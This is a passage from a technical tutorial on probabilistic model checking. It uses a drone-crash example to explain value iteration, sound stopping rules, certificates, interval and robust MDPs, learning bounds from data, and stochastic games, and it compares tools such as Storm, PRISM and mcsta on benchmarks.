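Each line with "calm" or "gust" is one row of the drone's table, and `s'` stands for the next state. The "stop" line keeps the drone in the same state once it has landed or crashed. With the query `Pmax=? [ F s=3 ]`, the model checker computes the highest probability of eventually reaching state 3.

To build the state space, the tool starts from the initial state, follows every action to every possible successor, and repeats this for each new state until it finds no new ones. A short description can produce many states. Volk and colleagues model a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A version with two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away has 90 states, while the full game has about 22,500.

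Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024), in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, timed this step on 204 models with a limit of 30 minutes each. Storm's standard engine built 202 of them and the Modest Toolset built 194, mostly in similar times. An experimental engine in the Python library Momba, running on 16 cores, was on average 9.1 times as fast as its single-core version.

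One tool can also build a state space and pass it to another for analysis. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) introduces a common binary file format for this, which PRISM, Storm and mcsta all support. In one example, Storm built a model of an attack on Bitcoin with 11,475 states, merged equivalent states to leave 7,551, and wrote the file, all in under 3 seconds. mcsta has an algorithm that suits this model better than Storm's, and it completed the analysis in 13 seconds, whereas Storm alone had not finished after two minutes.

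### Turning a property into a target

Many requirements concern the order of events, such as "after a battery warning, the drone does not cross the road until it has recharged". Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses them with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". The model checker translates the formula into an automaton, a machine that follows the run and records only what matters for the formula. It then builds a product model, in which each state pairs a model state with an automaton state. This turns the original question into one about reaching certain pairs.

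Suppose we want the highest probability that the drone comes near the obstacle at least twice and then crashes. The automaton counts the visits up to two, and the target is the crash state paired with a count of two. The worst adversary sends a gust on approach, then calm air on the first visit to near-obstacle, because a crash at that point would not count. From the second visit on, it sends only gusts. The drone reaches its second visit with probability $0.4 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.128$ and crashes from there with probability 0.625, so the highest probability is 0.08.

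This adversary makes different choices on different visits to the same drone state, so it needs memory. It doesn't need memory in the product model, because the count is part of the state. However, the product model is larger, with up to as many states as the two sizes multiplied together.

For requirements about endless behaviour, such as returning to a charging station again and again, the tool first finds the sets of states in which a run can stay forever while meeting the requirement, then uses those sets as the target.

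### What the graph settles

Some probabilities depend only on which moves are possible. No path leads from the goal to a crash, so the goal has the value 0. The tool also searches for the states from which the adversary can make a crash certain, which have the value 1. It fixes these values before it does any arithmetic.

The model checker can also divide the remaining states into groups whose members can all reach one another, and solve each group after the groups it leads to. The values a group needs from other groups are then already final. Approach and near-obstacle form one such group because the drone can move back and forth between them.

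*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such preparation helps. Solving group by group clearly helped most methods, but merging states with equivalent behaviour almost never saved as much time as it took. mcsta's search for states with value 0 or 1 made some models slower to solve.

### Three ways to solve the equations

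For the drone, the equations are still

$$x = \max(0.1\,y,\;\; 0.4\,y), \qquad y = \max(0.8\,x + 0.2,\;\; 0.5\,x + 0.5),$$

with $x$ for approach and $y$ for near-obstacle.

**Value iteration** starts with an estimate of 0 for both. Each round substitutes the current estimates into the right-hand sides to get new estimates. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation started from 1, which will be useful below.

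| Round | approach, from 0 | near-obstacle, from 0 | approach, from 1 | near-obstacle, from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.256 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.248 | 0.62 | 0.256 | 0.628 |

If the estimate starts at 0, then after $k$ rounds it equals the highest probability of a crash within $k$ steps. A drone on approach can crash only after an even number of steps, so its estimate changes only every second round.

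In practice, tools store each new estimate immediately, so later updates in the same round can use it. If the tool updates near-obstacle first, approach reaches 0.248 after three rounds instead of six. Hartmanns and colleagues found that updating the states in random order made value iteration two to eight times slower than using Storm's default order, which begins with the states closest to the end of a run.

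**Linear programming** turns each option of the adversary into a constraint:

$$\text{minimise } x + y \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \ge 0.1\,y,\;\; x \ge 0.4\,y,\;\; y \ge 0.8\,x + 0.2,\;\; y \ge 0.5\,x + 0.5,$$

with $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1. We minimise even though we want the adversary's maximum, because the constraints already force each value to be at least as high as every option makes it. The smallest values that satisfy them all are $x = 0.25$ and $y = 0.625$. A general-purpose solver can do the rest.

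**Policy iteration** starts with any memoryless adversary, computes its exact crash probabilities, and then switches each state to the option that looks worst for the drone given those values. Suppose it starts with calm air everywhere, so that $x = 1/46$ and $y = 10/46$. A gust on approach would raise $x$ from about 0.022 to $0.4\,y$, or about 0.087, and a gust near the obstacle would raise $y$ from about 0.22 to about 0.51. The adversary switches to gusts in both states, and the new values are 0.25 and 0.625. Calm air would now give only 0.0625 and 0.4, so no switch would raise either probability and the algorithm stops. It always finishes, because every round improves the adversary and there are only finitely many memoryless ones.

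Linear programming is the best of the three methods in theory, because it can solve every MDP in polynomial time while the other two need exponential time on some models. Most tools still use value iteration by default, and researchers are still improving it. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues, 2025) presents a version that guesses the value of a state and tests the guess with a single update. If we guess 0.3 for approach, near-obstacle gets 0.65 and approach then gets 0.26, so the guess was too high. A guess of 0.2 leads to 0.24, so it was too low. The method was the fastest on 86 of 474 test problems, typically by about a quarter or more. On most of the others, all the methods were either very fast or about equally fast.

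### When to stop

Value iteration approaches 0.25 but never reaches it, so the tool needs a rule for stopping. For years, tools stopped when the estimates hardly changed from one round to the next, which can give badly wrong answers.

For example, a circling drone might crash with probability one in ten million in each round, land with the same probability, and otherwise keep circling. Crashing and landing are equally likely, so the probability that it eventually crashes is 1/2. A tool that starts from an estimate of 0 gets $10^{-7}$ after one round. If it stops when the estimate changes by less than $10^{-6}$, it will stop there and report a risk five million times too small. If it instead waits until the estimate grows by less than a millionth of its own size, it will run for about 900,000 rounds and stop at 0.083. Estimates that start from 0 never exceed the true value, so stopping early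 always understates the risk of a crash.

Reinforcement learning mostly avoids this problem by discounting, which gives later events less weight. Each round then shrinks the error by a fixed factor, so a small change between rounds means that little error is left. Discounting isn't an option in verification, because a crash in the thousandth minute is as bad as one in the first.

Hartmanns and colleagues constructed a harder case with only about 40 states. The run moves along one of two chains, and at each step it returns to the start with probability one half. At any point, the adversary may instead jump to the end of a random chain. Jumping looks best at first, and the better plan appears only after tiny changes in the computed values have spread back along the whole chain. The lowest and highest probabilities of reaching the target are 1/3 and 2/3, but plain value iteration returned 0.247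 and 0.500 in both Storm and mcsta.

A sound method also needs an upper bound. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) reports that popular model checkers had no upper bound for plain value iteration until about a decade ago. Three variants of value iteration now provide one.

- **Interval iteration** runs value iteration twice, from 0 and from 1, as in the table. The true value always lies between the two results. After six rounds the drone's crash probability is between 0.248 and 0.256, and the tool stops when the gap is small enough.
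- **Optimistic value iteration** runs from 0 only, then adds a small amount to every estimate and checks whether the result is an upper bound. Adding 0.01 after round 6 gives 0.258 and 0.63. One update turns these into 0.252 and 0.629. Neither value rose, which proves that 0.258 is an upper bound for approach. The same attempt after round 2 fails, because the value at near-obstacle rises from 0.51 to 0.605, so the tool continues with more rounds.
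- **Sound value iteration** also tracks the probability that the run is still undecided. With constant gusts, a drone on approach has crashed within two steps with probability 0.2 and is still flying with probability 0.2. From near-obstacle the figures are 0.5 and 0.2. The highest crash probability $V$ from either state therefore satisfies $V \le 0.5 + 0.2\,V$, so $V \le 0.625$. For approach this gives at most $0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.625 = 0.325$, while interval iteration has only reached 0.4 after two rounds.

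Rounding can still spoil these bounds. Ordinary floating-point numbers keep about 16 digits, and on a long enough version of the two-chain model, the increases become too small to affect the last digit, so the estimates stop changing. Computing with exact fractions avoids this but is much slower.

### If the drone may hover

Suppose the adversary has a third option on approach, a headwind that holds the drone in place for one step. The first equation becomes

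$$x = \max(0.1\,y,\;\; 0.4\,y,\;\; x).$$

Hovering cannot cause a crash, so the worst-case probability is still 0.25. But the equations now have infinitely many solutions. Any $x$ from 0.25 to 1 satisfies both equations when $y = 0.5\,x + 0.5$, including $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. The correct solution is the smallest one.

Value iteration from 0 still finds the correct value, 0.25. Starting from 1, it stays at 1 because hovering preserves whatever value approach has. Interval iteration would therefore report a range from 0.25 to 1 however long it ran.

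The cause is an end component, a set of states where the adversary can keep the run forever and can move it between any two states in the set. Here the approach state with the headwind option is an end component on its own. Tools find all the largest end components by graph search and merge each into a single state, keeping only the options that lead out. This removes the hovering option, so the two sequences again converge to the same value. The goal state would cause the same problem if the graph analysis had not fixed its value at 0, because the drone stays there forever and the state's equation is $g = g$.

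End components also complicate the last step of the pipeline, extracting a worst-case adversary. In each state, the tool must pick an option that both attains the maximum and makes progress towards the target. With $x = 0.25$, the gust and the headwind both attain the maximum, but an adversary that always picks the headwind never causes a crash.

### How often the answers are wrong

Hartmanns and colleagues ran all these methods on 80 benchmark problems, of which 35 involve computing a probability and 45 an expected cost or reward. Each run had four processor cores, 16 GB of memory and 15 minutes, including the time to build the model. They counted an answer as wrong if it differed from a known reference result by more than 0.1 percent of that result. Nine problems had no reference result, so this check could not detect errors on those.

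| Method | Accepted answers | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain value iteration, Storm | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| plain value iteration, mcsta | 72 | 7 | 1 |
| interval or optimistic value iteration, Storm | 77 each | 0 | 3 each |
| exact rational search, Storm | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| linear program, Gurobi solver in Storm | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| linear program, HiGHS solver in mcsta | 38 | 1 | 41 |
| exact linear program, SoPlex solver in Storm | 10 | 0 | 70 |

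Rational search is a version of value iteration that uses exact fractions. Plain value iteration was the fastest method overall, but about one in thirteen of its answers was wrong. The sound variants in Storm, including sound value iteration, gave no wrong answers.

In mcsta, the same sound algorithms did much worse. Optimistic value iteration gave 2 wrong answers, while interval iteration gave 12 and sound value iteration gave 13, both more than the plain method. Hartmanns and colleagues attribute these errors at least partly to bugs in the code that merges end components, and they are fixing those bugs. Proving an algorithm sound does not rule out such bugs in its implementation.

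Linear programming performed worse than its theoretical advantage suggested. Its answers can also be wrong, because solvers accept small violations of the constraints. For the circling drone, the constraint is $c \ge 10^{-7} + (1 - 2 \times 10^{-7})\,c$. The wrong answer $c = 0$ violates it by only $10^{-7}$, which is within Gurobi's default tolerance of $10^{-6}$. In a separate test on the 80 problems, Gurobi gave 9 wrong answers with a tolerance of $10^{-3}$ and none with $10^{-9}$. But no tolerance is safe for every model. Even at $10^{-9}$, both Gurobi and HiGHS failed on the two-chain model once the chains had more than 28 states.

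Policy iteration can also fail if it evaluates each adversary only approximately. Suppose the adversary has two options. The first crashes the drone with probability 0.1. The second almost always returns the drone to the same decision, but otherwise crashes it half the time. An adversary that always chooses the second option causes a crash with probability 0.5. But policy iteration first evaluates choosing the second option once and then going back to the first, which raises the probability only slightly above 0.1. A small numerical error can hide this gain, in which case the algorithm stops at 0.1. Using exact fractions prevents this. Exact policy iteration solved 50 of the 80 problems when it worked group by group, twice as many as rational search.

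These results depend on the choice of problems. Hartmanns and colleagues kept only models that fit in memory and that at least one algorithm had solved within two minutes, so the success rates are weak evidence of how the algorithms perform on very large models. They also tested 200 models used in a runtime monitoring application to estimate the current risk from a history of observations. Those models often return to their initial state, as the two-chain model does, and plain value iteration was wrong on many of them. Policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better.

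### Certificates that anyone can check

A certificate is a piece of evidence that lets someone check an answer without trusting the tool that produced it. For an upper bound on the drone's crash probability, two numbers are enough. Take 0.3 for approach and 0.7 for near-obstacle, and apply one update:

$$0.4 \times 0.7 = 0.28 \le 0.3, \qquad \max(0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2,\;\; 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.65 \le 0.7.$$

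Neither value rises, which proves that the crash probability from approach is at most 0.3. Suppose value iteration starts from 0, so that its first estimates don't exceed the certificate. Raising an estimate never lowers the result of an update, so the next estimates can't exceed the updated certificate, which is no higher than the original. The same holds after every update, so the limit of the estimates, which is the true value, can't exceed the certificate either. This is the invariant rule for loops from the section on previsions, applied to a list of states. Optimistic value iteration uses it to test its guesses, and a later section extends it to continuous spaces.

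The certificate remains valid if the drone may hover, because hovering leaves the value 0.3 unchanged. Lower bounds need more care, as they did for loops. With hovering, an update does not lower the value 1 in either state, but 1 is not a lower bound.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap by adding a whole number to each state that bounds the number of steps to the target. The steps may use only options that do not lower the state's claimed value. A certificate with claimed values of 0.2 for approach and 0.6 for near-obstacle is valid, because a gust keeps both values at least that high and can lead to a crash in two steps from approach and one from near-obstacle. If the claimed value is 1 for both states, only hovering preserves the value at approach. The checker rejects this certificate because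 hovering leads back to approach, so approach's step count would have to exceed itself.

Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that valid certificates always give true bounds, and generated a checker from the proof. The checker computes with exact fractions. To produce certificates, they adapted exact policy iteration and interval iteration in Storm. Ordinary interval iteration often produced invalid certificates because of rounding. It did better when it rounded lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and when each update kept a small share of the old value. Together, policy iteration and interval iteration solved and certified 396 of 447 problems. Checking the certificates also revealed bugs in Storm during development.

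Generating a certificate typically made exact policy iteration take at most twice as long and interval iteration 1.5 to 4 times as long. The verified checker usually took less than 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states, and it spent much of that time reading the file. It guarantees the bound for the list of states and transitions it receives. Nobody has yet verified the software that turns a PRISM description into that list, so a bug there could still lead the checker to certify a bound for a model that doesn't match the description.

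### How large a model can be

Explicit methods store every state and every transition. A model with 100 million states, two options per state and five possible successors per option has a billion transitions. At 12 bytes each, these take up 12 GB before solving starts. Brázdil and colleagues put the limit for standard value iteration at a few million states, beyond which both time and memory run out. In the certificate experiments, runs usually finished within a minute on models with up to 100,000 states and usually exceeded the 15-minute limit on models with more than ten million. mcsta can keep parts of a model on disk, which eases the memory limit.

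Symbolic methods store the model as a decision diagram, as in the previous section, which stores identical parts only once. The diagram's size depends on how regular the model is. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues compared both approaches on stochastic games, which include MDPs as a special case, using one processor core, 8 GB of memory and a 10-minute limit. PRISM-games and Tempest extend PRISM and Storm, respectively, to games.

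| Game | States | PRISM-games, symbolic | Tempest, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe navigation | 17,052,941 | 111 s | over 10 min |
| investors | 14,569,251 | 63 s | 171 s |
| many end components | 30,002 | 263 s | 17 s |
| many end components, larger | 75,002 | over 10 min | 99 s |

The symbolic tool solved the largest game but failed on a smaller one with 75,002 states. Both tools used plain value iteration here, so none of these answers came with an error bound. Far larger models can still be solved if they are very regular. The patient monitoring network that Storm solved in the previous section, for example, has far too many states to list one by one. Decision diagrams lose their advantage when most states have different values, because few parts are then identical.

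Partial exploration avoids building most of the model. The method of Brázdil and colleagues simulates runs, adds states as it meets them, and keeps a lower and an upper bound for each. Unexplored states keep the bounds 0 and 1. The current bounds guide the simulation towards the states that matter most, and the algorithm stops when the gap at the initial state is small enough.

Suppose a drone leaves its usual flight area with probability at most 0.001, whatever the adversary does. The tool can then ignore everything outside that area, however many states it contains, and the result will be off by at most 0.001. If the adversary can steer the drone out of the area at will, the tool has to explore the outside as well. The saving therefore depends on the model's structure, and no particular number of states marks the limit. Brázdil and colleagues report that the method needs only a small fraction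 of the states for some models, but Hartmanns and colleagues note that for others it is slower than building the whole model.

Simulation alone needs even less memory, but most simulation methods either choose the adversary's moves at random or try only a sample of adversaries. Because another adversary may be worse, these methods give at best a statistical lower bound on the worst-case crash probability, whereas verifying a safety limit requires an upper bound.

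## Uncertain probabilities: interval models, robust MDPs and games

In the drone model, a gust near the obstacle causes a crash with probability exactly 0.5. That number must be estimated from a limited number of test flights or simulator runs, so it may be wrong. A more careful model gives a range, such as 0.45 to 0.55, and lets the adversary pick any value within it.

Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, define a robust MDP as an MDP with a set of permitted transition functions in place of a single one. The most common kind is the interval MDP, which gives each transition a lower bound $\ell$ and an upper bound $u$. For state $s$ and action $a$, the adversary may pick any distribution in

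$$\mathcal{P}(s,a) = \Bigl\{\, \mu \;:\; \ell(s') \le \mu(s') \le u(s') \text{ for every successor } s', \;\; \sum_{s'} \mu(s') = 1 \Bigr\}.$$

Other robust MDPs limit how far the whole transition distribution may be from an estimate. Still others list a few complete models, one of which is correct.

Suppose every probability in the drone's table may be off by 0.05 in either direction. The adversary still chooses a gust, the worst wind in both states, and now also raises the chance of reaching near-obstacle from 0.4 to 0.45 and the chance of a crash there from 0.5 to 0.55. The equations become $x = 0.45\,y$ and $y = 0.45\,x + 0.55$, so the worst-case crash probability from approach rises from 0.25 to $9/29$, or about 0.31.

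### The worst distribution within the intervals

Robust value iteration is ordinary value iteration with a second maximum inside the first:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_{a}\; \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} \mu(s')\,V_k(s').$$

The controller's policy is fixed here, so $a$ ranges over the adversary's options, such as calm air and a gust. The set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is convex, and the inner maximum is the set's prevision $F^+$ applied to the current estimates.

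A short procedure finds the inner maximum. For example, suppose three successors have failure values 1, 0.5 and 0, with probability intervals $[0.1, 0.4]$, $[0.2, 0.5]$ and $[0.3, 0.6]$.

1. Give every successor its lower bound. This uses up 0.6 of the probability and leaves 0.4.
2. Raise the worst successor as far as its upper bound allows. It goes from 0.1 to 0.4, which leaves 0.1.
3. Give what remains to the next worst. It goes from 0.2 to 0.3, and the third successor stays at 0.3.

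The worst-case failure probability is $0.4 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.55$. No other permitted distribution gives a higher probability of failure, because any change would move probability from one successor to another with a lower failure value. Assigning probability to the successors in the opposite order gives the best case, 0.25. Using the upper bound for both bad successors would give 0.65, but the probabilities would then add up to 1.2 even with the third at its lower bound.

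One could also list the corners of the set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, treat each as a separate option for the adversary, and solve an ordinary MDP. However, the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of successors, as Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025) note in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*. If twenty successors each have the interval $[0.04, 0.06]$, each corner sets ten probabilities to 0.06 and the other ten to 0.04, so there are 184,756 corners. The procedure above finds the right corner directly by sorting the successors.

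Users of these tools have to specify two directions of optimisation, and it is easy to pick the wrong pair. For a finished controller, the wind and the uncertain probabilities must both be chosen to maximise the drone's crash probability. PRISM writes this query as `Pmaxmax`. Storm calls it the "cooperative" setting, because the actions (here, the wind's) and the probabilities are chosen towards the same goal. In Storm's "robust" setting they are chosen towards opposite goals, which suits a controller that is still choosing its actions. For the drone, that setting would return 0.195 instead of 0.31, which understates the worst-case crash probability and so is not a guarantee.

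### The same unknown in several states

A coin has an unknown probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and a system fails if two tosses come up heads and then tails. If heads has the same probability $p$ on both tosses, the probability of failure is $p(1-p)$, which is between 0.24 and 0.25. An interval MDP needs a separate state for each toss, because it has to record that the first came up heads, and each state has its own interval. The adversary can therefore set the probability of heads to 0.6 on the first toss and 0.4 on the second. Tails then has probability 0.6 on the second toss, so the maximum probability of failure rises to $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. The minimum falls to $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ with the opposite choices, and the range widens from 0.01 to 0.2.

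The second answer assumes rectangularity, meaning that the adversary picks the probabilities for each state and action independently of all the others. The set of permitted transition functions is then a product of small sets, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. The figure of 0.36 is exact if the environment can change the coin between tosses, but it is a sound but loose upper bound for a single coin with a fixed bias.

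Robust value iteration depends on rectangularity, because it finds the worst distribution one state at a time. If states share an unknown, the value that is worst for one state may be mild for another, so the adversary has to choose the single value that does the most harm across the whole model. Suilen and colleagues summarise how hard this is, using results by Wiesemann and colleagues. The table covers the worst case of a fixed policy, measured in discounted rewards. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

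| Unknowns that depend on each other | Convex set | Non-convex set |
|---|---|---|
| none | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| only those of different actions in the same state | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| those of different states | NP-hard | NP-hard |

In the middle row, the answer depends on what the adversary sees. Suilen and colleagues give an example in which two actions depend on the same unknown, and any value that lowers the expected reward of one raises that of the other. A controller that chooses between the actions by coin toss can guarantee an expected reward of 75 if the adversary must fix the value first, but only 55 if the adversary sees which action the controller took before fixing it.

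A run may also visit the same state many times, as the drone does with the state approach. The adversary might have to keep its first value on later visits, or it might be free to change it. Iyengar proved that with rectangularity both rules give the same best worst-case reward, and Volk and colleagues note that both give the same probability of eventually reaching a state in an interval MDP. The results can differ when there is a deadline, because the worst value with many steps left may not be the worst with one step left.

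Small intervals can have large effects. In the fruit-picking board game that Volk and colleagues use to demonstrate Storm, players who choose well win with probability 0.631 if the die is fair. If each side may instead have any probability between 5/36 and 7/36, their chance of winning ranges from 0.43 when the die's probabilities are chosen to hurt them to 0.80 when they are chosen to help. Part of this range may come from rectangularity, which allows the die to have a different bias in every state of the game. A real loaded die would keep the same bias throughout.

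### Bounds from data

Intervals can come from geometry, when someone cuts a continuous space into cells, but most come from counting. Suppose a transition occurs in a share $\hat p$ of $n$ independent trials, and its true probability is $p$. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance of a large error:

$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

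trials are enough for an error below $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. An error of 0.01 with 99 percent confidence takes $\ln(200)/0.0002$, or about 26,500 trials, for a single transition probability. Halving the error takes four times as many.

A proof needs all the intervals to be right at once, so the verifier divides $\delta$ among them. With a million unknown probabilities, each needs about 95,600 trials, only 3.6 times the 26,500 needed for a single probability. The bigger difficulty is that the trials must cover every action in every state. For the drone in a gust near the obstacle, 26,500 trials would mean about 13,000 crashes, so it is better to run them in a simulator. The intervals then describe the simulator, and someone still has to show that it matches the real world.

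Hoeffding's bound requires more trials than necessary for rare events because it allows for the most variable case, a probability of one half. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact probability of each possible count. If a transition never occurs in about 530 trials, this interval puts its probability below 0.01 with 99 percent confidence, whereas Hoeffding's bound needs 26,500 trials.

No number of trials can show that a transition is impossible, but the result of verification sometimes depends on whether it is. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tossing a coin until it shows heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance and 0 if it has none, and no finite run of tails can show which is true. Learning methods therefore assume that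 the user knows either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for those that are.

They also assume that the probabilities stay the same while the data are collected. Samples can narrow the interval for the probability of a crash in a given gust, but they can't show what an attacker will do next, so the attacker's choice has to remain nondeterministic however much data there is.

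### Checking the data more than once

The usual way to learn a model is to collect samples, compute intervals, solve the interval MDP, and repeat until the resulting range is narrow enough. Kueffner and colleagues found that six earlier papers used the entire permitted error $\delta$ in every round. This invalidates the guarantee, because a 99 percent interval is reliable only at a sample size fixed in advance, and here the stopping point depends on the samples. They prove that, for some true probabilities and small enough $\delta$, anyone who recomputes a standard interval after every sample will, with probability 1, eventually get an interval that excludes the true value.

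A simple fix is to allocate half of $\delta$ to the first round, a quarter to the second, and so on. This is sound but wasteful, because it treats each round as a new experiment even though the rounds share most of their data. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, intervals that are correct at all sample sizes simultaneously with probability at least $1-\delta$.

One way to construct them is to keep a score against each candidate value. Suppose the candidate is a fair coin, and a forecaster predicts heads with probability 0.8. Each head multiplies the score by $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, and each tail by $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. If the coin is fair, these factors average to 1, so the expected score never changes. Ville's inequality then guarantees that a score starting at 1 has at most a 1 percent chance of ever passing 100. Ten heads in a row bring it to 110, which rules out the fair coin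 with 99 percent confidence, no matter when one checks. In the actual method, the forecast before each toss comes from the earlier tosses, and the interval contains every candidate whose score has stayed below $1/\delta$.

Their best method tests whole distributions over successors. It computes only the highest and lowest average that the value iteration step needs, without computing an interval for any single transition. Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on 16 models of moderate size, with two minutes per run. On average, this method needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while a sound method from 2019 needed 50 times as many. An improved version of the old loop, with Clopper–Pearson intervals and a slower schedule for using up $\delta$, needed 5.9 times as many, so a good part of the gain doesn't require confidence sequences.

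### Learning a shared unknown

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, reduce the number of samples needed by using what engineers know about a system's structure. One of their test cases is a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The chance that a command arrives is a weighted sum of the two channels' reliabilities. The weights are known and depend on the rover's position, while the reliabilities are unknown but the same everywhere.

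Suppose data from two positions, each using only one channel, put the first channel's reliability between 0.88 and 0.92 and the second's between 0.68 and 0.72. At a position that weights the channels equally, the chance must then lie between 0.78 and 0.82, even if the rover has never been there. For an unvisited position, ordinary interval learning would have to allow any value from 0 to 1. The method also pools samples from transitions that have exactly the same formula.

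The constraints from all positions together define a region of possible reliabilities. Using that region exactly would bring back the NP-hard problem of unknowns shared between states. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore let the adversary choose a different point of the region for each state and action. The result is rectangular and still sound, but some looseness remains. In the example of the two coin tosses, pooling their data would narrow the interval for the bias, but the adversary could still pick a different bias for each toss.

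The region can also be empty, meaning that no values of the reliabilities fit all the intervals. If the assumed structure is correct, this happens with probability at most $\delta$, so an empty region is evidence that the engineers' formula is wrong. Treating the intervals separately would not reveal this error. The method is part of PRISM, and on models with up to 1.7 million states it gave substantially tighter bounds than interval learning from the same data.

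### When the controller still has choices

So far the controller's policy has been fixed. If it isn't, the controller tries to lower the crash probability while the adversary tries to raise it, and the model is a stochastic game. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one side, which makes the choice there. Suppose the drone on approach can also take a detour over open water, where it crashes with probability 0.12 in any wind. The equation for approach gains a minimum:

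$$x = \min\bigl(\max(0.1\,y,\; 0.4\,y),\;\; 0.12\bigr).$$

The equation for $y$ is the original one. The direct route now has a worst-case crash probability of 0.224, so the drone takes the detour and $x = 0.12$. If the air stays calm, the detour is a much worse choice, since the drone would crash on the direct route only about 2 percent of the time.

A robust MDP with an active controller is a game of this kind. The controller picks an action, the adversary picks a distribution from the permitted set, and the next state is drawn at random from that distribution.

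In a concurrent game, both sides choose at the same moment. Suppose the drone passes an obstacle on the left or the right while an attacker jams one side. Jamming the left always brings down a drone that passes there, and jamming the right does so half the time. If the drone passes on the left with probability 1/3, it crashes with probability 1/3 whichever side the attacker jams, and no other strategy guarantees a lower probability. The lowest crash probability the drone could guarantee would be 1/2 if the attacker saw its choice first, and zero if the drone saw the attacker's choice first. Both sides must randomise to do well, so value iteration has to solve a small linear program for every state at every iteration.

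Turn-based games are already harder to solve than MDPs. In 1992 Anne Condon showed that deciding whether a game's value exceeds one half is in both NP and coNP, so a yes or no answer always has evidence that can be checked quickly. The problem is therefore unlikely to be NP-hard, but her result doesn't provide a fast algorithm. Checking a finished controller is easier in theory than finding the best one, because once the controller is fixed, only an MDP remains to be solved.

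Designers can also leave the controller some freedom. Huynh and colleagues compute, for each state, a set of actions that are all safe enough for any probabilities within the intervals. A learned controller can then pick freely from these sets. In their example, a robot can reach its goal by one fast move or by two medium ones, and must get there with probability at least 0.65. Only the fast move is allowed if the transition probabilities may be off by 0.1, but both options are allowed if the error is at most 0.05, so better data gives the controller more choice. The method maximises the total number of allowed actions, and it handled models with hundreds of thousands of states on a laptop.

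### Knowing when to stop in a game

Value iteration works for turn-based games, taking the maximum in the adversary's states and the minimum in the controller's. As with MDPs, a guaranteed answer also needs upper bounds, which can fail to converge to the true value in end components. Merging each end component into one state solves this for MDPs but not for games.

Suppose a drone hovers between two positions, A and B. At A, an adversary controls the wind and can either force a landing that crashes with probability 0.3 or push the drone to B. At B, the drone can either attempt a landing that crashes with probability 0.5 or return to A. Returning is better for the drone, and since endless hovering never causes a crash, the adversary's best choice is to force the landing at A. The crash probability under optimal play is therefore 0.3 from both positions. However, upper bounds that start at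 1 stop decreasing at 0.5, because the bound at each position then supports the same bound at the other. If the landing at B instead crashes with probability 0.1, the drone chooses to land there. The crash probability is then 0.1 from B but still 0.3 from A, so it would be wrong to merge the two positions and give them a single value.

The remedy, called deflating, is to find parts of an end component whose states seem to have the same value, and lower their upper bounds to that of the best exit available to the side trying to reach the target. In the first version, that exit is the landing at A, and both bounds drop to 0.3.

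*Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger, 2025) extends sound value iteration to games. The method helps most when the system usually stays in its current state. For example, if each step has a 98 percent chance of staying, a 1 percent chance of reaching the target and a 1 percent chance of failing to reach it, interval iteration takes 682 rounds to reach a precision of one in a million, while sound value iteration takes one. Handling end components required a new proof, and Azeem and colleagues present the work as theory with a prototype, not as a faster tool.

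### What the tools can do

QComp 2023, a comparison of verification tools by Andriushchenko and colleagues, tested several of them on turn-based games. Of the tools that stored every state, Tempest was usually the fastest, but it used plain value iteration, while PET used interval iteration with deflating and guaranteed an error of at most one in a million.

| Game | States | Tempest, no error bound | PET, guaranteed |
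|---|---|---|---|
| avoiding an opponent | 1,436,404 | 13 s | 58 s |
| person in a hallway | 2,025,000 | 101 s | 40 s |
| investors | 4,058,751 | 40 s | 153 s |

The investors game with four million states was the largest that any tool solved with a guarantee. On versions of the games with more than 14 million states, every method with a guarantee timed out, and PET also failed on the game with 75,002 states and many end components. An extension of PRISM-games that uses the same interval iteration algorithm and programming language as PET was slower on almost every model. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute this difference to engineering alone.

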